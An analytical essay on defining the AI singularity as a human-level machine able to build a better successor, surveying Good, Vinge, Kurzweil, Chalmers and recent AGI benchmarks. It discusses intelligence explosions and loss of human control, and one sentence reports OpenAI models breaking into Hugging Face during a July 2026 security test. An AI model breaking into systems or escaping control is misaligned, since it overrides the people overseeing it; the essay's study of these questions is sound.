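# Defining the AI singularity as a human-level machine that can build a better one

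## What "singularity" has meant and the four conditions examined here

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which greater-than-human intelligence, usually artificial, transforms the world so quickly or deeply that past experience is no longer a guide. The idea developed in the 1950s and 1960s, and a science-fiction writer gave it its present name in the 1980s. People began arguing about it publicly again in 2026, when several heads of AI companies said that the singularity had begun. People use the word to mean quite different things.

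One definition makes the singularity a threshold that somebody could check. The singularity happens when people create an intelligence at least equal to the average human's that can produce a more advanced one. A stricter version adds that humans must understand and control the process. This combination has no known author, though the history of most of its parts can be traced.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ on how many tasks and which humans to compare it with. Superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system builds a better one, which then builds a better one, and so on. An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI.

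### From mathematics to machines

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. Its value grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero from above, and the function is undefined at zero.

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell applied the word to human affairs in an 1873 essay. He wrote of "singular points" where an influence too small to notice has a large effect, as when a spark starts a forest fire, and where prediction becomes impossible. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a book chapter on the term's competing uses, counts the essay among the forerunners of the modern idea.

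Most histories start later, with John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the first electronic computers. In his obituary, *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about how technology kept speeding up and changing the way people live. These changes seemed to be leading humanity toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase of an undated conversation, although Transpolitica and many others print it as von Neumann's own, and it does not mention thinking machines.

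Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, put the machine in. In a 1983 magazine piece that Transpolitica quotes at length, he predicted that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Ten years later he worked this up into an essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, expected the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways in which science might achieve what he called "this breakthrough":

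- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge himself considered superhumanity the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. His essay treats human-level machines mainly as a stage on the way to superhuman ones. He wrote that if people can build a human-level machine at all, there is little doubt that they can build more intelligent ones shortly afterwards.

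*The singularity is near* (Kurzweil, 2005) shifted the emphasis from machine intelligence to the pace of change. In the passage that Transpolitica quotes, the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that human life "will be irreversibly transformed". He set its date at 2045, in a sentence reproduced in Prometheus Root's review of the book, *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected human-level computers by 2029, according to Penguin's page for the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*. In the sequel's blurb, AI passes human level by the end of this decade and becomes superintelligent in the 2030s, but the name Singularity is reserved for 2045, when Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains directly to AI. His Singularity therefore comes sixteen years after human-level AI. The threshold definition, applied to the same forecast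 of machine capabilities, gives a date in or soon after 2029.

### Early disagreement and later sortings

By the late 1990s the term "singularity" had a following, but there was very little agreement on what it meant. The economist Robin Hanson tried to have the idea properly examined in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open debate followed on a mailing list from 6 to 20 September. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), a book chapter, collected comments by eight of the contributors.

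The philosopher Nick Bostrom found three separate claims in the word "singularity": that progress becomes nearly vertical, that superintelligence arrives, and that the future beyond becomes unpredictable. Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third failed, there would have been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge got wrong. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another. He also thought it was a mistake to include unpredictability in the definition, because doing so discouraged people from thinking about what they could foresee.

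Others disputed the substance, on different points. Max More, a philosopher and a leading figure in the transhumanist movement, was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that drastic superintelligence would follow at once. He noticed that most of Vinge's audience doubted the human-level machine but accepted that superintelligence would quickly follow from it. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, questioned whether smarter machines would dominate everything that humans care about, since humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth. Alexander Chislenko remarked that for most people the world had already become unpredictable. Hanson himself thought the future would be hard to predict, as usual, but not impossible. He complained in a mailing-list message, which Yudkowsky (1998) quotes and answers in *Singularity*, that many people see big, fast change coming but few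 agree on what it is or why they expect it.

In *Singularity*, his reply on the list, Vinge (1998) narrowed his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and progress after it would be qualitatively less understandable than past advances. He left everything else open, including the speed. He considered a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity all possible, and ranked no singularity second in likelihood. He also mentioned a man in the audience at a 1982 AI conference who thought the gentlest version had happened centuries ago. Vinge's definition is broad enough to allow that view, so it will not settle many disputes.

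The best-known classification of ideas about the singularity comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who identified three schools. Kurzweil's school, Accelerating Change, holds that technological progress speeds up because each advance helps produce the next. Vinge's school, Event Horizon, holds that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind from anything we know. The third school, Intelligence Explosion, holds that smarter minds build still smarter minds in a feedback loop. It goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who named the phenomenon in 1965.

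Each school makes a modest core claim and a strong one. Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support each other but the strong ones contradict each other. For example, someone might forecast the year 2099 by extending today's computing trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim that nobody can predict what a superior mind will do. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because progress would depart from the old trend once it ran at the speed of transistors. A definition of the singularity that combines all three strong claims is therefore inconsistent.

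Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature. Three roughly match Yudkowsky's schools. A fourth is the emergence of superintelligence, with or without a feedback loop, and a fifth is technology in general improving the tools that make technology. The remaining four are a shift to a new form of organisation, as when one kind of mind succeeds another; a crisis brought on by growing complexity; the inflexion point, where growth is fastest and begins to slow; and progress that becomes infinite in finite time. Some of these meanings have little in common. The inflexion-point meaning places the singularity at the moment when acceleration ends, while Kurzweil's describes a period of extremely rapid change. Sandberg also saw confusion over whether what matters is a point in time, a process or a long historical trend.

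Lance Eliot, an AI researcher who wanted to apply the idea to law, narrowed the list to what AI itself does. *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (Eliot, 2020) offers three readings: (a) AI reaches human intelligence, (b) AI exceeds it and becomes superintelligent, and (c) AI spawns further intelligence in an explosion. Some people insist on one of these, others on two or all three, which makes seven combinations. Eliot settles for (a) alone for two practical reasons: people could copy a human-level AI all over the world, which would be momentous enough, and nobody has a good criterion for telling a superintelligence from a human-level system that looks like one. The threshold definition is closest to (a) plus the first step of (c), because it requires a human-level machine that can build a better one but doesn't specify how far the improvements continue.

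### A capability, a growth rate or a limit on prediction

In plain words, the conditions are these:

- Parity: people create an intelligence, and it at least equals the average human.
- Successor: that intelligence can produce a more advanced one.
- Understanding: humans understand the process.
- Control: humans control it.

Parity is Eliot's reading (a) with a particular human as the benchmark. Thorstad (2024) uses the same benchmark in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, but as a starting point, since the hypothesis he criticises is that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. The successor condition comes from Good, who reasoned that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Good also hinted at the control condition, because he called such a machine the last invention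 humanity need make only if it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Of the four conditions, understanding has the least precedent in earlier definitions of the singularity. Writers on the singularity more often expect understanding and control to fail, and some include that failure in the definition. The legal scholar Benjamin Alarie does so in a passage that Eliot quotes.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the Good line its most careful modern statement. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reserves the word for the intelligence explosion, whether or not faster computing or a divergence to infinity comes with it. In a later reply to his commentators, Chalmers describes a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones. Set beside the four conditions, the main definitions look like this:

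| Definition | Parity | Successor | Understanding | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965), on the "ultraintelligent machine" and the explosion | Higher bar: the machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity | Yes: it could design even better machines | No such condition | A proviso on the benefit, outside the definition |
| Vinge (1993) | Higher bar: greater-than-human intelligence, by any of four routes | An expected consequence | The reverse: old models fail | The reverse: a runaway "beyond any hope of control" |
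| Kurzweil (2005) | A milestone in 2029, sixteen years before the Singularity | No such condition; technology as a whole accelerates | No such condition | No such condition |
| Chalmers (2010) | Higher bar: the series runs to superintelligence | Yes, in every generation | No such condition | No such condition |

None of the four writers sets the bar at the average human. The looser form of the threshold definition is therefore easier to meet on that count than Good's, Vinge's or Chalmers's definition, and an event could satisfy it without satisfying any of theirs. Events could also happen in a different order from the one the wording suggests. Eliot records the view that a system well below human level might set off an explosion and pass human level almost at once. Such a system would build a successor before reaching human level, so the definition would apply only to a later machine in the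 series.

The larger difference is in the kind of thing each definition describes. Parity and successor are capabilities of a system, and a system could have them even if progress were slow. Sandberg illustrates this with a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant at X and machine intelligence grows linearly, Y = a + bt. Machines match humans at t = (X − a)/b and then surpass them, but progress never accelerates. The change may still feel abrupt, because people are poor at noticing differences among intelligences far below their own.

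Definitions by growth rate need a different curve. Let X now stand for the stock of knowledge, growing at the rate dX/dt = gX^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ = 1, X grows exponentially but stays finite at every date, whereas if φ is above 1, X goes to infinity at a definite date. For example, if φ = 2, g = 1 and X starts at 1 when t = 0, the solution is X = 1/(1 − t), which is the curve 1/x again, with its singularity at t = 1.

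Sandberg writes that few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible, but that a model that predicts it may still fit well until some factor outside the model intervenes. Such a model need not include AI or any intelligence greater than human. In one by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg discusses, larger populations invent more technology and better technology supports larger populations, so growth becomes infinite in finite time.

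A limit on prediction differs from the other meanings because it depends on who is predicting. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. An average club player reaches that limit long before a grandmaster does. Chislenko's remark about most people in 1998 raises the same problem for the singularity as a whole, because its date under this meaning would depend on the observer.

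That is a fair argument for preferring a definition based on a capability. Two people who disagree about the future can still agree on a test of whether a machine equals the average human, provided they first agree on how to measure it. The drawback is that the definition alone no longer explains why the event would matter. Yudkowsky makes this complaint about the inflexion point, arguing that a thesis needs premises and a conclusion and that a definition by itself has neither. The same complaint applies to the threshold definition until somebody adds an argument about what follows from a better successor. Still, it seems healthier to make that argument openly than to build its conclusion into the meaning of the word.

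### What counts as created

Software clearly meets the condition that "people create an intelligence," even if nobody meant to create one, though other candidates are less clear. Vinge imagined researchers caught by surprise, protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. Transpolitica likewise allows that AGI could emerge by accident when people recombine existing components, much as a chemical reaction can run without any chemist knowing the outcome in advance. Such an accident would meet the looser definition but fail the stricter one's requirement of understanding. Vinge's awakened network probably meets the condition too, as far as its computers go, because people built every part, even if no one set out to build the whole.

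Brain emulation copies a particular brain into software that then runs as the person did. Evolution supplied the design, but engineers would bring the running mind into existence, so it is reasonable to say that they created it. An accurate copy of an average person would equal an average person, so parity follows almost automatically. The successor condition is harder to meet. Vinge noted in his 1998 reply that uploading, in its most conservative form, yields only what he called weak superhumanity, in which the same mind runs at a higher clock rate and participants "would not become much greater within themselves".

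Enhanced humans are harder to place, because an enhancement raises an intelligence that already exists. Two of Vinge's four routes depend on them. He thought enhancing humans was probably much easier than building pure AI, because in humans nature has already solved the hardest development problems. LessWrong, the discussion site where Yudkowsky's ideas found much of their audience, also accepts that people with computer-augmented or genetically altered brains could drive an intelligence explosion.

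Counting enhanced humans would also mean that the singularity happened more than thirty years ago. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test in existence. If that pair counts as a created intelligence, it had passed the average human by then, and pairs like it were already designing the next generation of workstations. The sensible course is to leave enhanced humans out, although this excludes a path that Vinge took very seriously.

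A definition of the singularity should exclude human reproduction, which Chalmers calls the currently standard method of creating human-level intelligence. Taken literally, reproduction meets the parity condition, since the average child grows up to be an average human. It even comes close to meeting the successor condition. Hanson pointed out in his 1998 comment that average IQ scores had risen dramatically over the preceding century, so whole generations outscored their parents.

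Chalmers excludes ordinary reproduction by asking whether improving the method would produce better minds, and he sees no reason to think that better sex would produce geniuses. A blunter approach is to define "create" as engineering a new mind outside biological reproduction. This definition includes software and emulations but excludes children, even genetically engineered ones.

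## Matching the average human

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence, and the parity condition uses the lowest. He calls a system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be well past AI+.

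The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the 2026 claims, uses a stricter standard. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he draws on Good and takes the singularity to be a step beyond an AGI that can do anything a person, even an expert, can do. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, also separates human-level from superhuman intelligence, and his "intelligence singularity" requires the superhuman kind.

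Several definitions of AGI set the benchmark at roughly the level of a skilled professional, who falls between the average person and the best one. Peter Voss, who claims to have helped coin the term, defines AGI in a collection on the site Globaia as a computer system that matches the cognitive abilities of a "smart, well-educated human" in real time. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". These benchmarks differ in the tasks as well as the people. Voss leaves out physical abilities, whereas the charter covers any work with economic value but requires AI to outperform humans at only most of it. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also considered a purely financial benchmark, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, reject that benchmark because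 the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

Anyone testing for parity must first decide whether the machine has to understand anything or only act as if it does. Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, so a system that produces the right outputs qualifies whether or not it is conscious. The tester must also fix the date of the comparison, because IQ scores rise over time, as Hanson mentioned. In his reply to critics, Chalmers puts the rise at about three points a decade, which testers hide by resetting the average to 100. At that rate, a machine that equalled the average person of a century ago would score about 70 on a current test. Chalmers sets his baseline at current human standards, which seems right if that baseline then stays fixed.

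### Whether human level is a special point

Writers who expect an intelligence explosion often treat human level as the threshold for rapid progress. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that machines and humans would probably be evenly matched only briefly before humans fell behind. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thinks this gives humans too much importance. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he places human intelligence on a wide spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human. He adds that human intelligence is a distribution rather than a point, and asks whether a machine has to pass the average human or the smartest one ever before runaway growth begins.

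Walsh's broader reason is historical. Copernicus showed that the universe doesn't revolve around the Earth, Darwin showed that humans differ little from apes, and Walsh expects AI to teach a similar lesson about human intelligence. He allows that a tipping point may exist somewhere on the spectrum of intelligence but sees no reason why it should be at the human level. The same article still predicts superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

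This argument weakens forecasts of an intelligence explosion more than it weakens the threshold definition. A definition can set its threshold anywhere, much as the law can make people adults at eighteen even though they don't change suddenly on that birthday. But if nothing special happens at human level, the event's importance has to come from the other condition, that the machine can build a better one.

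Defenders of the idea reply that human level is special because humans are the only creatures on Earth intelligent enough to design new intelligence, which would not depend on reproduction and evolution to improve. Walsh answers that this argument assumes its conclusion. Humans may not be clever enough to design a machine that could start a singularity, and even a superhuman machine might not be able to start one.

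That is a fair criticism of a prediction. It is only partly effective against the threshold definition, because by the time a machine meets the parity condition, people have already shown that human intelligence is enough to build one. The reply has a different weakness here, because teams of specialists build advanced AI. If the ability to design intelligence marks a special point on the spectrum, that point is probably above the average human, though whether an average intelligence could build AI is a separate question. The point could also be below human level, if a less intelligent system can set off an explosion, although Chalmers thinks humans are the clearest case of a system that can amplify intelligence.

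### One ladder or many

Walsh still assumes a single spectrum of intelligence. University of Sydney professors Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter reject that assumption in an article published by the university, *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They argue that the word "surpass" misleads people, because "there is no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". As they see it, human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs, which learns continuously by acting in the world. An AI model has no body or needs, and it is a static mathematical object between prompts. Yet it has trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, and it outperforms nearly all of us at drafting a contract or writing code while remaining hopeless at some things that any child can do. Riemer and Peter say the question of whether humans or machines are more intelligent "does not compute".

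The first of two claims here is that machines lack something essential to human intelligence. Chalmers's critics variously said that this was understanding, embodiment or culture. He replied that engineers could build these in, for instance by giving an AI a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems. Rosenbloom's distinction between humanlike intelligence, which resembles ours in form, and human-level intelligence, which is comparable to ours in degree, also helps answer the claim. Parity requires a match only in degree, just as a crane can match a person's lifting strength without having muscles.

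The second claim, that no common scale exists, is harder to answer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a related objection to Chalmers, that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers responded that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. That answer works well for parity, where the benchmark is a human, but it doesn't show that a single number can measure intelligence.

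A single number can summarize a person's ability fairly well because people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. Chalmers points out that these correlations need not hold in artificial systems. In 2023, Rosenbloom judged that language models had superhuman generality in some ways and fell short of most people in others, which he called "unhumanlike". A good exam result is therefore a much weaker guide to a language model's other abilities than to a student's.

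Chalmers therefore restates his argument without the word "intelligence". He needs only cognitive capacities, meaning specific abilities that can be compared between systems, such as programming or a particular kind of reasoning. Riemer and Peter make this sort of comparison when they write that AI beats nearly everyone at drafting contracts. So their objection rules out ranking systems on a single scale of intelligence, but not on separate scales for specific abilities. A test of whether a machine matches humans then needs a list of abilities, a group of humans to compare with and a rule for combining the results, and people can reasonably disagree about all of these.

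### Which humans to compare with

In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a scheme that rates systems on performance (how well they do something) and generality (how many things they do). *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists its performance levels as Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and a Virtuoso system the 99th. The chess computer Deep Blue counts as a Virtuoso, but a narrow one. The 2024 paper lists Competent AGI as not yet achieved.

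A Competent system must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults, which is far above the average person on tasks that few people have learned. Suppose one adult in ten can write working computer code. The median coder then outranks the nine tenths who can't code and half of the tenth who can, or 95% of adults. On tasks that everybody does, such as following a conversation, the two benchmarks are nearly the same.

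A later Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the ordinary meaning of "average". It would give people and machines the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same access to tools. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, it would calculate the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms. The sample would represent adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.

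That restriction raises the bar only slightly, at least in the United States. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) reproduces census figures for 2022 showing that 9% of Americans aged 25 and over had not completed high school. Even if schooling tracked ability perfectly, the median person in the restricted sample would outrank only about 55% of all adults. The gap would be wider in a country where fewer people finish school. Hendrycks and colleagues choose a more demanding benchmark, the "well-educated adult". Only 37% of the same American population held a bachelor's degree or more, so on the same assumption the median graduate would outrank about four in five adults. Hendrycks and colleagues set the bar higher still, because they say full marks represent a "highly proficient" person rather than anyone with a college degree.

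Burnell and colleagues describe three possible results. A system may fall below the human median on one or more faculties, exceed the median on all ten, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten. They regard the first result as a sign of significant cognitive weakness and say that a system with the second matches at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but very few people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were independent, the share would be (1/2)^10, or about one person in a thousand. Because human abilities are correlated, the real share must be larger, but it would reach half only if the correlation were perfect. Most people in the sample would therefore get the first result and count as having "significant" weaknesses. A machine that beat the median on all ten would do what most humans can't, so it would be odd to call it average.

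### When the abilities are uneven

The rule for combining abilities can decide the verdict on its own. Imagine that the average human scores 100 on each of ten abilities, while a system scores 150 on eight of them and 20 on the other two. Here are six ways of judging it:

| Rule | Result | Does the system match the average human? |
|---|---|---|
| Count the abilities at 100 or above | 8 out of 10 | Yes, if most abilities are enough |
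| Arithmetic mean | 124 | Yes |
| Geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) | 100.2 | Barely |
| Arithmetic mean, with every score capped at 100 | 84 | No |
| Harmonic mean (ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals) | 65.2 | No |
| Minimum | 20 | No |

The arithmetic mean also depends on the weights and the scale. The two weak abilities carry 20% of the weight here, and the system would fail if they carried more than about 38%. Chalmers and Walsh both observe that growth which looks explosive on one scale can look modest on a logarithmic one, and changing the scale has a similar effect on averages. Averaging the logarithms of the scores gives the geometric mean, which reduces the system's lead from 24 points to almost nothing. The minimum rule doesn't have this problem, because a score of 20 stays below a score of 100 however the scale is stretched.

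Hendrycks and colleagues applied a scheme of this kind to real systems. They took their ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results, and that underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each ability contributes up to 10% of an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI. The tasks are often simple for people. Under long-term memory storage, for example, a system has to remember the gist of a story it met earlier. One test of memory retrieval asks how Napoleon won his South African campaign, to see whether the system knows that there wasn't one. The scores for two OpenAI models were these:

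| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

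These scores are graders' judgements, not the results of an automatic test, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other graders might give different totals. Their list is also open to dispute. It gives speed the same weight as reasoning, whereas Chalmers, for instance, assumes that an increase in speed alone does not increase intelligence.

The total attracted the most criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, complains that a system could earn nine points for processing speed and none for memory storage, and asks whether something that can't retain new information between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turns the complaint into a formula. If the scores are s₁ to sₙ, he combines them as

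((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)

and varies the exponent p, which controls how far strengths may make up for weaknesses. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1 and approaches the minimum as p falls without limit. By his calculation GPT-5 scores 58% at p = 1 (a point above the original figure), 16% at p = 0 and 0% at p = −1. Averaging over the whole range from −1 to 1 gives 24%, against 7% for GPT-4.

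The 16% depends on how Fourati handles zeros. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, and GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive constant. A smaller constant would give a lower mean. His approach is more informative about which improvements would help. Raising memory storage from 0% to 30% of its maximum would add only three points to the arithmetic mean, but it would lift the geometric mean from 16% to the mid-fifties. He also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results of roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles. This is weak support, since there is no particular reason for the two percentages to match.

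The dispute concerns partial scores, not the pass mark. Hendrycks and colleagues cap each ability's contribution to the total at 10%, so brilliance in mathematics can't make up for a missing memory, and a system can reach 100% only by getting full marks on everything. At that point the mean and the minimum are the same. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accordingly concludes that the systems in the 2025 study fail by the standard of the well-educated adult, because parity has to hold across the whole profile. Below 100%, the total can mislead, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

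A strict minimum would rate a blind person far below average because they would score close to zero on visual processing, yet nobody concludes that blind people are less intelligent than average. The same goes for deaf people and auditory processing. Severe amnesia is different, because a person who can't form new memories can still talk sensibly but can't learn a job. It seems best for the parity condition to require at least the average human level in each ability that ordinary thinking and learning depend on, to give no credit for excess elsewhere, and to test the senses separately. The imaginary system with two scores of 20 would then pass if those scores were for sight and hearing, but fail if they were for reasoning and memory.

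### How recent systems compare

The GPT-5 scores date from October 2025, when Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% unlikely within a year. Several stronger models have appeared since, so 57% should not be read as the current score in late 2026. The zero for memory storage is probably still more accurate than the other scores. Riemer and Peter, in their University of Sydney article of July 2026, stress that a language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. Their example is the OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test that month and learned nothing from the experience. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Bostrom described the same gap to Business Insider, saying that using current AI is like working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

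A model can keep notes outside itself, so fixed parameters don't quite settle the question. Developers give models large context windows (the text that a model can take into account at one time) and search tools that fetch stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions", which use a strength to hide a weakness, and they doubt that long contexts will be enough for tasks that build on days or weeks of experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They admit that the same model then becomes more or less intelligent depending on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A system with a good external notebook might therefore meet the memory standard under one framework and fail it under the other.

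*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the 2025 definition doesn't state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when the person testing it supplies prompts. An average adult notices what needs doing and does it without instructions. If parity includes that, a machine that answers every question correctly may still fall short.

Burnell and colleagues have published no scores for real systems, and their charts show hypothetical ones. In March 2026 they judged that existing benchmarks could not reliably evaluate AI's cognitive abilities. Good tests existed for some faculties, including perception and problem solving, but there were large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the better tests were also public, so the questions may have been in a model's training data. The team was still working with academic researchers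 on tests that developers could not see in advance.

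## From a human-level machine to a better successor

The usual argument that an intelligent machine could build a better one takes up a single paragraph of a 1965 paper. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Written out in full, with a step that Good left unstated, the argument is:

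1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any human can.
4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is no better than the best machine that humans can design.
5. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
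6. The same reasoning applies to the machine that it designs, and to each one after that.

Chalmers supplied the fourth step. The argument depends on it because a machine that designs better than humans is certain to design better than its own designers only if those designers were human.

Step 6 needs a further assumption, that more intelligent systems are better at designing intelligent systems. The first machine is by definition a better designer than its makers, and its successor is also a better designer than any human, but the definition doesn't make the successor a better designer than the first machine. Chalmers calls a strong form of the assumption the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial one in the argument. The threshold definition requires only one better successor, so it can stop at step 5, before the assumption is needed.

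Even step 3 has a loophole, because it compares the machine with individual people, but teams build advanced AI. A machine could outperform any single engineer and still do worse than a thousand engineers working together, unless it could also run as a thousand copies.

An earlier version of the idea had no human benchmark. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once a machine is "good enough", people can put it to work designing an even better one. This wording includes the successor condition but not the parity condition, so the machine only has to be able to do that design work.

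### An average machine and its designers

The threshold definition requires much less than an ultraintelligent machine. If "equals the average human" replaces "far surpasses every human" in step 1, the argument shows only that the machine can design AI as well as the average human can, and the average human can't design AI at all.

Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average human to show that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what gets designed. The result, he writes, is "the difference between a computer and nothing of importance". He unintentionally illustrates the problem, since a machine at parity matches the average human, who in this comparison designs nothing of importance.

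Suppose the average human is at level 100 on a scale of ability, and designers at level 140 had to work at their limit to build a machine at level 100. That machine could not build another as good as itself, let alone a better one, because it would have to do the same job with 40 levels less ability than its designers had.

The particular numbers don't matter much. Suppose the best system people can build is a worse designer than they are. It then can't design a system better than itself with the same tools and resources, because people, being better designers, could have built that system too.

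The formal version of Chalmers's argument makes the gap wider. It requires that if one designer has 1.4 times the ability of another, the best system that the abler one can build is at least 1.4 times as capable. He needs this rule only for a rising series of systems, but applied to the example it sets these limits:

| Best system that level-140 designers can build | Best system that a level-100 machine could build, at most | Could the level-100 machine outdo itself? |
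|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71 | No |
| 140 | 100 | No, it could only equal itself |
| 154 | 110 | Perhaps |

So a machine that fails the successor condition when it is first built might pass later without changing, because people have improved the methods available to it. These are only upper limits. If AI design requires a minimum of talent, as most difficult work does, the level-100 machine might build nothing of value in any of the three cases.

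A machine of average human intelligence might still build a better one if its abilities were uneven. The definition asks for an intelligence *at least* equal to the average human's, so a machine with ordinary common sense and an extraordinary talent for AI design would qualify. Chalmers mentions a theoretical system, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, that could improve itself while remaining below human level overall. It would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was worthwhile. Nobody had implemented one when Chalmers wrote in 2010, and he saw large practical obstacles.

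The machine would also have a better starting point than its designers had. They had to discover a method that works, whereas the machine could read their code and papers. A mechanic can often improve an engine he could never have invented. The machine's advantage is greatest while easy improvements remain, and it shrinks as people make them.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a sympathetic commentary on Chalmers, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software agents "whose intelligence is high enough to construct the next generation". He assumes the successor condition instead of deriving it from parity, which is reasonable if the subject is what happens afterwards.

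### From AI to AI+ by an extendible method

Chalmers starts his own argument at the average human, so it bears directly on the threshold definition. It climbs through his three levels, from AI (at least the average human) to AI+ (above the most intelligent human) and then AI++ (superintelligence):

1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
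4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these long periods to be conservative, though many advocates of the singularity expected it much sooner. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

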